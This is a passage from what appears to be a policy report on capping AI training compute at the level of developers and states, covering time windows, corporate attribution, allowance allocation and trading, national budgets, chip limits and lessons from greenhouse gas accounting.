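A cap on a developer's total covers all the training an organisation does, including experiments, failed runs and models it never releases. The developer in the last example used 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a sweep and 10^24 in total on four final models, and every rule for dividing the sweep among the models had flaws. Under a developer cap, regulators would count all 3 × 10^24 FLOP without dividing the sweep. Pausing a run and calling the rest a new one doesn't change the sum, so regulators don't need to define where a run ends.

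A cap on a developer's total training compute still requires separating training a model from running it, because the cap leaves out the compute used to serve customers. It should include the compute used to generate the answers a model learns from in reinforcement learning, and the compute a developer uses to generate its own synthetic data. AI agents that do research are a harder case. An agent that writes code and plans experiments doesn't adjust any weights, but it may speed up development as much as an experiment would. Larsen and Dean's proposed limit on compute used to improve capabilities would presumably cover such agents, while a cap on training FLOP alone would not.

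### Why the total needs a time window

Suppose the law allowed each developer a total of 10^26 FLOP over its lifetime. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year would run out after five years and could then train nothing, not even a small update to fix a flaw. But its founders could get a new allowance by starting another company.

A yearly allowance avoids this, but the law has to define the year. With calendar years, a developer could train the same weights with 10^26 FLOP in December and another 10^26 in January. Each month's training would take about 93,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A rolling window, which limits the total over any 12 consecutive months, would make the developer wait until the following December to use the second 10^26.

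Shorter windows spread the training more evenly. With a limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a quarter, a developer could still use 10^26 in a year but would need all four quarters to use it all on one model. With an extremely short window, the cap becomes a limit on FLOP per second. An allowance of 10^26 FLOP a year averages 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which about 7,900 H100s can sustain at 40% utilisation.

The law also has to specify what happens to unused allowances. The nearest existing proposal for yearly allowances is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which aims to reduce the energy AI uses and help smaller companies compete. Its scheme covers only running models for customers, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap that included development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Companies could save unused allowances for later years, as they can in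 many emissions trading schemes. Under a training cap, a company that saved its whole allowance for four years could put 5 × 10^26 FLOP into a single model in the fifth. Unused allowances should therefore expire, or at least carry over only in small amounts.

### One large model or a hundred small ones

An allowance of 10^26 FLOP a year permits one run of 10^26, ten of 10^25 or a hundred of 10^24. The cap limits how much training a developer does in a year, and so the pace of its work, but the developer can use the whole allowance on one model. A run of 10^26 is a hundred times the limit in the MIRI treaty. The developer can also train the same weights with another 10^26 each following year.

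Most developers would want to keep experimenting. A developer that split its allowance the way OpenAI split its research compute in 2024 would have about 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP for final runs. If it stopped experimenting for a year and used its existing methods, it could train a model with five to ten times as much compute.

Small budgets don't seem to push companies to concentrate their compute on final runs today, since even MiniMax and Z.ai use far more for experiments. Under a cap, though, a developer might shift compute from experiments to final runs if it feared a rival was about to overtake it, especially if it could copy the rival's methods.

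### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for regulating AI at the level of the company. They propose special oversight for any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the test could use spending on compute instead.

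This threshold would trigger oversight, not cap compute. A company above it would take on duties, which might range from publishing information about its riskiest work to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these, and none of their examples limits how much compute a company may use.

Some of their reasons apply very well to a cap. They list questions that anyone writing a rule based on a model's training compute has to answer, such as whether to count work twice if a run crashes and repeats it, and whether to count a training technique that didn't help. Under a developer cap, all of it counts. They also point out that companies constantly fine-tune and combine models, so it's hard to say when a model is new. Casper and colleagues raise a similar problem with models that differ only by a little fine-tuning, and suggest that policymakers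 may want to regulate developers or whole model families instead. A developer's yearly total is the same however many models its work is counted as.

Other reasons apply only to oversight. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about companies that guard their algorithms badly or fail to notice a saboteur on the staff. Inspectors who oversee the whole company can check for these problems, but limiting its FLOP would not address them.

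Their hope that legislators would rarely need to update the trigger doesn't apply to a cap either. A spending test only has to separate very large developers from the rest. Even a 50% error in measuring OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute or MiniMax's $141 million wouldn't move either company across a $1 billion line. Under a cap, measurements have to be accurate for any company close to the limit. A compute cap also loosens as algorithms improve, and a cap in dollars would loosen even faster. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, a fixed budget buys about 4.5 times as much after five years.

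Much of their case against thresholds for models rests on the loose link between training compute and capability, an objection that applies equally to a cap on a developer's training FLOP. The developer cap also limits experiments, but given Barnett's results, that only partly answers the objection.

### What the critics say

Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues call generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested. Small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by measures such as number of employees. Meanwhile, a huge company in another industry could come under the rules because it is trying out AI.

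The second half of this criticism hardly applies to a compute cap. The cap wouldn't affect a bank with 200,000 employees and a few small models, because the bank's training total would be small. The report warns about ordinary business measures that ignore what is particular to AI, like the $500 million revenue test that, as Maldonado notes, California uses for its strictest rules.

The point about small companies is much harder to answer. A company with a yearly allowance of 10^26 FLOP could train 25 models, each with as much compute as DeepSeek's R1. Preventing even one such model would require a cap below 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would shut down most of the research at every large developer.

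Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models from smaller companies, but reply that frontier companies would still pose distinct risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". That position is reasonable for oversight, which can begin with the largest companies and extend to others later. It is less suited to a cap, because smaller rivals would catch up with the companies the cap restrains.

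### Who counts as the developer?

Large AI companies have subsidiaries, investors, partners and suppliers, so the cap needs a rule for whose training to add together. Suppose a parent company trains with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. Its 80%-owned subsidiary uses 3 × 10^25, and a joint venture it owns equally with a rival uses 2 × 10^25. An independent company under contract to build a model with the parent uses another 2 × 10^25 on that project.

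| Test | What the parent must count | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Its own training | 6 × 10^25 |
| Ownership share | Its own, 80% of the subsidiary's and half of the joint venture's | 9.4 × 10^25 |
| Control | Its own and all of the subsidiary's | 9 × 10^25 |
| Control plus formal partnership | Its own, the subsidiary's and all the training in both joint projects | 1.3 × 10^26 |

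Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, only the last test puts the parent over the limit.

If a cap counted each legal entity separately, a company could evade it by setting up a new subsidiary whenever it reached the limit. Assigning compute to owners in proportion to their shares prevents this, and corporate carbon accounting offers the same option. But a pension fund that owns 10% of five developers would then have a compute total, even though it has no say in what any of them trains.

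A control test assigns compute to whoever decides how to use the chips, which fits the purpose of a cap better. But it leaves a loophole for joint ventures. If two rivals each own half of one, neither controls it alone, so its compute is counted separately and it gets its own allowance. The two companies could set up ten joint ventures and gain ten allowances.

Casper and colleagues close this gap by defining a developer so that it can include several legal entities in formal partnership. They wanted to address a trick in which one company partly trains a model and publishes the weights, and another downloads them and continues training. If the two have a contract to do this, they count as one developer.

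That definition works well for its original purpose, counting the compute behind one model. Applied to a company's yearly total, it could group far too many companies together. If company A has a partnership with B, and B has one with C, all three might share an allowance even though A and C are competitors. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its partner, so on a literal reading everything the two companies train would count toward a single total.

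It would be better to give companies under common control a single total, and to have partners in a joint project keep separate totals that each include all of the project's compute. If partners could divide the compute between them, ten developers, each capped at 10^26 FLOP, could together train a model with 10^27. If each counted the whole project, they could not build a larger model together than any one of them could build alone. Some operations would count toward several companies' totals, but only once in each. Small collaborations would be little affected, since a joint project of 10^24 FLOP would use only 1% of each partner's allowance.

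Contractors and cloud companies need a different rule, because they often train models for someone else. Casper and colleagues would count what a developer buys or outsources as well as what it does itself. The customer that orders the training should therefore count it toward its cap, even if a contractor writes the code and a cloud company owns the chips. Otherwise a developer could outsource every run above its allowance, and a large cloud company would use up its own allowance on its customers' work. A contractor that keeps the weights and later uses them for itself should count the training too.

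Spin-offs and mergers can change the allowance partway through a year. Suppose a company with a cap of 10^26 FLOP has used 8 × 10^25 by June and then turns its research laboratory into a separate firm. If the laboratory's count starts from zero, the split creates a new allowance of 10^26. The law could instead make the two firms share the remaining 2 × 10^25 until the window ends, and keep treating them as one developer for as long as they share staff, code or weights.

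A merger has the opposite effect. Two companies that have each used 7 × 10^25 would be 40% over the limit when they merged, even though neither had exceeded it alone. The merged company could keep both allowances until the window ends, but after that it would have only one. Developers would then prefer to cooperate by contract rather than merge, which is another reason to count joint projects in full.

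### Would companies split to gain allowances?

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that developers might spread their spending over several companies to avoid regulation, but answer that courts and regulators have dealt with this before. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for what their company does. US labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer, and bank regulators look for common control. They also think evasion would be easy to spot, since only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

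Europe's experience with another kind of company quota is less encouraging. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used in refrigerators and air conditioners, strongly warm the climate. Since 2015 the EU has limited the total amount of HFCs that producers and importers may sell there and divided it among them. Established companies received quotas based on their past business. Newcomers declared how much they needed and received proportional shares of what was available (European Commission, 2014).

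The number of companies in the bulk market then rose from just over 100 to about 2,500, according to the European Commission's *Availability of hydrofluorocarbons on the Union market* (2020). Many of the new companies appeared to belong to the same groups and often transferred quota among themselves. In its *Proposal for a Regulation on fluorinated greenhouse gases* (2022), the Commission complained of "rogue traders", importers who often had no connection to the industry and had entered it to speculate or profit from the quota system.

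Splitting was only one of the causes. Some of the newcomers were manufacturers who had decided to import their own gas. Prices had also risen to between 6 and 13 times their original level by early 2018, which would have attracted new sellers anyway. Registering as a gas importer is also much cheaper than becoming an AI developer. Under Denain and Wu's mid-range assumptions, 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million, so a company that used its full allowance would be hard to overlook.

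On the other hand, the EU had fixed the total supply of HFCs, so an importer that split into ten companies could only take quota from other importers. If every AI developer automatically receives 10^26 FLOP and there is no overall limit, a developer that splits into ten raises total legal training compute by 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Splitting would therefore damage the AI cap more than it damaged the HFC quota, even if fewer companies tried it. Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops on AI regulation in 2023, drew a similar lesson from American banking, where people break up large transactions to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold.

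The European Union (2024) has since adopted rules that treat all companies with the same beneficial owner as one when dividing the quota. The rules also allow only one company to register at each address and require newcomers to have three years' experience in a relevant trade. The ownership rule would be a sensible minimum for a compute cap, though it wouldn't catch independent companies that secretly work together. The experience rule would be a poor fit, because it would shut out every AI start-up for its first three years.

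Developers shouldn't apply the test themselves, whatever it is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns, based on New York's experience with an earlier AI law, that companies may not comply if they can decide for themselves whether a rule covers them.

### How large should each allowance be?

Equal allowances are the simplest option, but they would affect companies very differently. If all three companies paid the same price for compute, OpenAI's research budget for 2024 would have bought about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, Z.ai's 9.8 × 10^25 and MiniMax's 6.4 × 10^25. These rough estimates could change severalfold under different assumptions about prices and utilisation. Under an equal cap of 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have had to cut its training by more than 95%, while the two Chinese companies would not have had to cut theirs.

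That would greatly change competition, since Epoch AI doubts that companies can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute by working more efficiently. It would also give OpenAI the strongest reason of the three to split.

Bornstein and Bedi argue against equal allowances because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn some of them away. This is a good argument about running models, because the compute needed grows with the number of users. It is much weaker for training, since a developer can train a model once and serve any number of people with it.

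Allowances based on past use, known as grandfathering, are less disruptive. Each company receives

allowance = γ × past use

where γ is a fraction that the regulator can lower over time. If γ were 0.1, OpenAI would receive about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and Z.ai about 10^25. OpenAI would keep its 23-fold lead, and a new company would receive nothing unless the regulator held some compute in reserve. Developers that expected the law would also have a reason to train more in the years that set their allowance. And they could build up a stock of models before the cap began, much as European companies bought large quantities of HFCs before the limits took effect.

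Many emissions schemes avoid grandfathering by setting a benchmark, such as the carbon dioxide a steel company may emit per tonne of steel. Bornstein and Bedi adapt this to AI by multiplying a company's FLOP by a benchmark for the power each FLOP should need. That rewards efficient chips, but a cap meant to slow development can't work this way, because a company that performs more FLOP receives a larger allowance.

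### What if developers could trade?

Trading would let a developer that needs less compute sell part of its allowance to one that wants more. Bornstein and Bedi model a company that chooses how many FLOP to use, x, by weighing its models' errors against its costs. It tries to maximise

−x^(−k) − ax

where a is the cost of a FLOP and k describes how quickly errors fall as compute grows. Without a cap, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price b per FLOP, it becomes

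x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

which is smaller. They wrote the model for running AI systems, but the algebra works equally well for training.

The model's result that companies use less compute follows from adding any positive price, so a tax would do the same. Under a real cap, the price would adjust until total use matched the total allowance. A company's own allowance doesn't appear in the formula for its compute use, because a company with a large allowance sells what it doesn't want and one with a small allowance buys more. In this model, the regulator's choice between equal and historical allowances determines who pays whom but doesn't affect who uses the compute. Real start-ups might not be able to borrow enough to buy the allowances they need, so the choice could still affect how much compute they use.

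Trading could also concentrate compute. Suppose ten developers receive 10^26 FLOP each, and one values better models ten times as highly as each of the others, perhaps because it has more customers. If k is 0.15, as in Pistillo and Villalobos's scaling law, that developer will end up with 10^(1/1.15) ≈ 7.4 times as much compute as each other developer. It will have about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the others will have about 6 × 10^25 each. It could then legally train a model with four and a half times as much compute as any developer could use without trading.

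A regulator could prevent this by limiting how much one developer may hold, for example to 2 × 10^26. It could also auction the allowances, so that a company would gain nothing by splitting into ten. But an auction would favour the richest bidders, and Bornstein and Bedi fear that making companies pay would drive them abroad. Without a limit on holdings, a tradable cap restrains only the developers' combined total, and any one developer can grow as large as it can afford.

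## What would a yearly compute budget for a state cover?

A yearly budget for a state directly caps the total compute used for training under its jurisdiction. The government promises to keep that total below a set number of FLOP each calendar year, and other governments hold it responsible if it doesn't. The government can divide the allowance within the country as it likes. Splitting a company into ten doesn't give the country more compute, because all ten draw on the same national total.

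The total has to include military and intelligence projects, since otherwise a government could move its largest run into the defence ministry. It also has to include training runs too small to be reported. If students and small firms carried out 10,000 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires approval, they would use 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total. A government could estimate this amount from surveys and chip sales without a report on each run.

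Within the country, the government could auction the allowance, distribute it according to past use, or keep it all for one national project. Aguirre concedes that hardware controls on compute look "a lot like a nationalization of computation" at the country level, though he thinks that is safer than governments merging with AI companies to control the most powerful software. A national budget would go further toward nationalization, because officials would decide every year who may train and how much.

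### Has anyone proposed one?

Nobody seems to have worked out such a budget. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that most would regulate models above a certain amount of training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list no national total among the limits in their eight proposals. Miotti's treaty would make governments report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, information a budget would need, but it doesn't limit a country's total. Al Ramiah and colleagues include "compute usage quotas" among the rules a global regime could set. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses using control over compute to redistribute AI development between countries and to change the overall pace of progress.

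The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a much more detailed plan from July 2026, limits AI capabilities and doesn't set a yearly FLOP budget for either country. In this scenario, which the project recommends but doesn't predict, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

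The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 is probably the closest any government has come to writing a national compute quota into its rules. It capped the computing capacity that suppliers could export to most countries, but it did not limit how much training a country could do with the chips it imported. It also required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025.

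The case for a budget therefore has to start from its parts.

### From chips to a budget

The hardware formula for one run also works for a country:

yearly training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds in a year × share of chip time spent on training

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents, runs them at 40% utilisation and uses them only for training. The total is

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP

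That is enough for about 1,260 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, or for about 300 models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek's R1. If the chips spend half their time serving users, both numbers fall by half.

Real countries have far more or far fewer chips than this. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China. If each is about as fast as an H100, China's chips could perform 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year and the world's about 2.5 × 10^29, though much of that capacity goes to running models. Fudan University, citing Reuters, describes US export approvals that allow around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 NVIDIA H200 chips each. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 for this calculation, so one company's full purchase could perform 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

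A country's chip capacity is only a rough guide to how much compute it uses, because raising utilisation from 40% to 60% yields 50% more compute from the same chips. But capacity does give other governments an upper bound on use. At full rated speed all year, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so a country that declared that many chips but reported more compute would have to have undeclared chips.

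### One enormous run

A country could use most of its total on one model, as a developer could under a developer cap. With a budget of 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP, the country in the example could do a 10^27 FLOP run, a thousand times the MIRI limit, in about 289 days. That would leave 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP for everyone else.

A government is also better placed than a company to concentrate compute, because it can order developers to pool their chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the United States could carry out a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, nearly 6,000 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, if it invested $244 billion a year for three years. That is the same share of the US economy that the Apollo programme took at its peak. A yearly budget would rule out a run of that size only if it were set below 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

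The country could also keep training the same weights every year, as a developer could with a yearly allowance. After three years, the model would have been trained with a total of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

When a training run crosses New Year, it's simpler to count each day's operations in the year the chips perform them than to assign the whole run to one year. Half of a steady run from the start of October to the end of March would then count toward each year's budget. If the whole run counted in the year it finished, a developer could avoid the count by never declaring it finished, and if it all counted in the year it started, the government would have to rely on an estimate of its total compute.

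### Saving and borrowing between years

If a treaty let states save unused allowances, they could save up for one very large run, just as companies could. After four years without training, the country in the example would start the fifth year with 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but its 100,000 chips could use only a fifth of that in a year. It would need 500,000 chips to use all of it in that time, so saving would give a government a reason to build up its chip stock while its training total is low.

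Saved operations also become more useful as algorithms improve, so a treaty meant to slow progress would have to let them expire or reduce their number at least as fast as algorithms improve.

Borrowing from next year's allowance is even riskier, because the country might leave the treaty before repaying. Astral Codex Ten points out that such agreements are fragile. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A government that expected a compute treaty to fail would want to borrow as much as it could beforehand.

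Some flexibility is still useful, since no government can make its AI industry use exactly the budgeted amount of compute. A country might carry over up to 2% of its budget in either direction, with 1.5 times any overshoot deducted from the next year's budget. For the country in the example, 2% is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is small for a state but enough for 25 runs at the MIRI limit.

### Whose training is it?

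Suppose a firm from state A uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model in a data centre in state B, on chips owned by a company from state C. Each state could plausibly argue that the training should count toward another state's budget.

| Rule | State that counts the training | How to avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | B | Train in a country outside the treaty |
| Who owns the chips | C | Sell the chips to a foreign company and rent them back |
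| Who orders the training | A | Order it through a foreign subsidiary |

B is the easiest state to hold responsible because its officials can enter the building, read the meters and cut the power. The MIRI draft makes governments report the runs in their own territory, Aguirre makes the jurisdictions that host AI systems responsible for enforcing his caps, and national emissions inventories also start from territory. But the training counts against B's budget even though A's firm keeps the model. If B has unused allowance, A can keep developing AI at full speed and report almost nothing.

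Counting compute by territory can also hide the size of a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a run that needs 100,000 H100s and uses 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30% more than training at one site, a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford it. If the centres were split evenly among four countries, a run of 10^27 FLOP would add 2.5 × 10^26 to each country's total. Each total would be correct, but no government could tell from its own total that the run had reached 10^27.

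The best public data is on who owns the chips. By Epoch AI's count, researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. But a company that rents out chips usually doesn't choose what its customers train, and it can change the owner's nationality by contract without moving the chips.

The customer's state is the natural choice if governments mainly worry about each other's progress, because A's firm decides on the training and keeps the model. But A's government can't inspect a data centre in B, so it would depend on records from B and C. The firm's nationality may also be unclear if its headquarters, parent company and researchers are in different countries.

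A ban doesn't require assigning each run to a single state. Aguirre's plan begins with a US pause on the largest runs. The pause would cover companies based in the United States, companies doing business there and anyone using chips made there. Several governments can forbid the same run without contradicting each other, but if several count it in their budgets, the world total will be too high.

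Counting compute by territory seems the best main rule for a treaty meant to slow AI progress worldwide, because each operation counts once and the responsible government can stop the work. The treaty would need a fallback for training in countries that haven't joined. That training could count towards the customer's state or, if that state is also outside the treaty, towards the state of the chips' owner. Territory would be a poor rule for a treaty meant to keep rivals level. Governments would have to track customers instead and accept the extra record-keeping.

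### Training and running models on the same chips

Like a developer cap, a training budget leaves out the compute used to serve customers. Bornstein and Bedi put OpenAI's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day and the compute for a typical prompt at 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At that rate, one company's chat service uses roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, more than half the budget in the example. If the budget included this compute, a country would have to train less whenever its AI products became more popular.

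Leaving inference out of the budget would help governments that want to slow research without idling their data centres. The Institute for Progress proposes that, if automated AI research becomes dangerous enough, incentives should shift resources from that research to running models and building applications, or to safety work. A national training budget would cause some of this shift by itself, since developers could still use their remaining chips to serve customers.

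But the same chips can both train and run models, so mislabelling a small share of the running can hide a lot of training. Say a country reports that its 100,000 H100-equivalents spent 20% of their working time on training and 80% on running models. If a tenth of the time reported as running models was actually spent on training, the country did 40% more training than it reported. Some of the mislabelling could be an honest mistake, because a model that writes answers for its own reinforcement learning looks much like one that writes answers for customers.

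*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by scientific advisers to the UN, lists the split between training and running models among the things that governments can verify now or will be able to verify soon. Until they can verify it reliably, the treaty could treat all chip time as training unless the operator shows otherwise. Governments would then have a reason to want good records, although operators with confidential customers would object.

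### Who gets how much?

A per-run cap can be the same for everyone, but under national budgets, governments would have to negotiate over shares. If they agreed on a world total of 10^28 FLOP a year, for example, they would still need to decide how much each state could use.

If the 193 members of the UN received equal shares, each would get 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Tuvalu would have as much as China. Under a territorial rule, countries with no AI industry could rent their allowances to foreign developers, much as some small countries register foreign ships. A firm that rented the full allowances of 20 countries would have access to more than 10^27 FLOP.

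Shares by population would give China about 1.7 × 10^27 and the United States about 4 × 10^26. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to this while American companies spend so much more than Chinese ones. Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years.

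Allocating shares by existing capacity would disrupt the industry least. China has about 5.5% of the chips in Epoch AI's count, so it would get 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of what it would get by population. Like grandfathering for companies, this method rewards states that build up capacity before the baseline year. The shares also depend on whether the attribution rule counts an American company's data centre in the Gulf towards the host's baseline or the American one.

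In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues of the AI Futures Project's plan that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment, while Washington would probably reject the concessions that might win China over. The problem is worse for a compute budget, because it would state the ratio between the two countries as a number. A compromise could allocate shares by capacity at first and move towards population over, say, 20 years. That would mostly postpone the dispute, and neither side could be sure the treaty would last that long.

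The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the whole approach. It thinks arms control's habit of counting and capping doesn't suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons. It also argues that slowing everyone else down helps China, which is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. The first argument would also rule out capping HFCs, which the EU does even though they are useful in millions of refrigerators. A national total does treat a medical imaging model and a frontier system alike, so a government would have to protect harmless work when it divided the allowance at home. The argument about China is harder to dismiss, since any limit that slows the leader more than its rivals will narrow the gap.

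### Limits on speed or chips instead

A treaty could limit how fast a country can compute instead of counting the operations it performs in a year. Several proposals include limits in FLOP/s, but these don't apply to a country's total computing speed.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to the speed of a running AI system, which is the number of operations behind its next output divided by the time between outputs. A country could run any number of systems at that speed, and the limit doesn't cover training. His lower figure of 10^18 FLOP/s triggers reporting for models and closer checks on clusters with fast connections between their chips. The US executive order of 2023 also used 10^20 FLOP/s, but as a reporting threshold for a single data centre, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains.

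Miotti's 2023 treaty sets no limit on computing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets one of 10^19 FLOP/s, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify whether it applies to a cluster, a company or a country. A limit on each cluster would let a country have a hundred clusters of 10,000 H100s, while a limit on the whole country would allow it only 10,000 H100s in total. At 40% utilisation, those 10,000 would perform 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

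A limit on a country's total computing speed would in effect limit how many chips it could have. A ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s, for example, allows 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would count chips instead of operations, and it wouldn't matter whether a chip was training a model or running one. Unused allowance saved from earlier years would do no harm, because the country would have no extra chips to use it on. Undeclared chips would still be a problem, as they would under a yearly budget.

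The best argument for limiting chips is that a country with a large stock could quickly do a lot more training if the treaty collapsed. A country with a million H100-equivalents could stay within a yearly budget of 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP by using a tenth of its capacity for training. If it then abandoned the treaty, it could perform another 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in about 36 days. With only 100,000 chips, it would need a year.

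Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, which pauses software progress from around 2030 but lets the world's compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, if the pause collapsed in 2033, an explosion would be 25 times faster than without the build-up, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. These multipliers are guesses about something nobody has observed, but a budget that ignores idle or reassignable chips would likewise let compute build up that could be used if the limits collapsed. Forethought accepts that the extra compute could also help make AI safer.

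In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter who had worked on the project suggested a variant that would heavily restrict the chip supply and let research on algorithms continue more slowly. The commenter guessed that this would often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Two of Koopmanschap and Barten's eight proposals, the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include caps on chip production. Such caps are unusually practical because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors. However, they can't shrink the existing stock, and they would raise the cost of using AI for everyone.

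A limit on chips is also an imprecise way to control training. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could still complete its run of 10^27 FLOP in 289 days if it left no chips for running models in the meantime.

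## What does greenhouse gas accounting show about keeping ledgers at several levels?

Governments and companies have counted greenhouse gases for decades, at levels similar to those a compute cap could use. The EU counts the emissions of individual industrial sites, companies add up their own, countries report national totals to the United Nations, and manufacturers calculate the footprints of single products.

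| Emissions ledger | What it covers | Who measures | Who checks | Main sources of error | Compute counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Emissions from one industrial site | The operator | An accredited outside verifier | Fuel meters, assumed carbon content, small units left out | Data centre |
| Company | Operations it owns or controls, plus its supply chain | The company | An outside auditor, if a law or investor requires one | Choice of boundary, industry averages used for suppliers | Developer |
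| National inventory | Emissions within the country's territory | The government | Expert reviewers under the UN climate convention | Leaks, farming and forests | State-year total |
| Product footprint | One product, from raw materials to disposal | The manufacturer or a consultant | Often nobody outside | Supplier data, division of shared processes | Lineage |

A single training run has no good counterpart in greenhouse gas accounting, because climate regulators have little reason to care whether a factory releases its carbon dioxide in one burst or over a year.

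Most emissions figures are calculations, since few sources have a meter on them. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* gives the usual formula:

emissions = activity data × emission factor × global warming potential

A company might multiply the litres of fuel it burned by the amount of gas each litre releases, then convert gases other than carbon dioxide into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Developers estimate training compute in much the same way when they multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. The MIRI draft's 16-bit equivalents serve the same purpose as the conversion to carbon dioxide.

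### Sites and the 20-megawatt rule

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, the operator of a power station or factory must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. The operator reports its emissions each year, and an accredited verifier checks the report. An operator with too few allowances pays a fine and must still hand over the missing ones.

A site that burns fuel generally enters the system if its total rated thermal input, the rate at which its equipment can take in energy from fuel, exceeds 20 megawatts (MW). The operator has to add up the ratings of all the boilers, turbines, furnaces and other fuel-burning units on the site. A site with five 4.5 MW boilers has a total of 22.5 MW, so it is included even though each boiler is far below the threshold. The same rule would suit data centres. Without it, a company could divide 10,000 chips into ten clusters on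 paper and claim that each was too small to regulate.

The calculation leaves out units under 3 MW, however. A site with eight 2.9 MW boilers has 23.2 MW of capacity but counts as zero in this test. Any minimum size creates this kind of loophole, including the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP, below which no approval is required. A minimum is easier to defend for boilers, because many small boilers can't combine their output into something more dangerous, as small training runs might.

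The addition also covers only one site at a time, so if a company has two 15 MW plants in different towns, neither enters the system. That makes sense for unrelated plants, but a compute rule would have to count linked data centres together, as the MIRI draft does.

Whether a site enters the system depends on its capacity, which an inspector can determine from the equipment before it is used, while the number of allowances depends on what the site emits. A compute regime could usefully do the same, registering data centres by their chips and then counting the FLOP they perform.

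Sites can also drop out of the system by shrinking. Under the scheme's directive, as consolidated by the European Union (2024), the operator of a site that falls below 20 MW because it changed its production processes to reduce emissions can choose to stay in for some years, so a company doesn't lose its place by switching to cleaner equipment. Compute regulators would worry instead about owners shrinking a site to escape the rules. A data centre that removed a few racks of chips to get below the threshold should probably stay on the register even if its owner objected.

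### One tonne in four companies' accounts

Companies mostly follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, standards written by a partnership of businesses, governments and campaign groups. The protocol began as voluntary, but governments increasingly write it into law. More than 40 jurisdictions have adopted or plan to adopt a disclosure standard that relies on it, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026). More than 22,000 companies disclosed environmental data through the reporting platform CDP in 2025, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2020.

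The Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from its own boilers, vehicles and factories. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from making the steel it buys to powering the products it sells.

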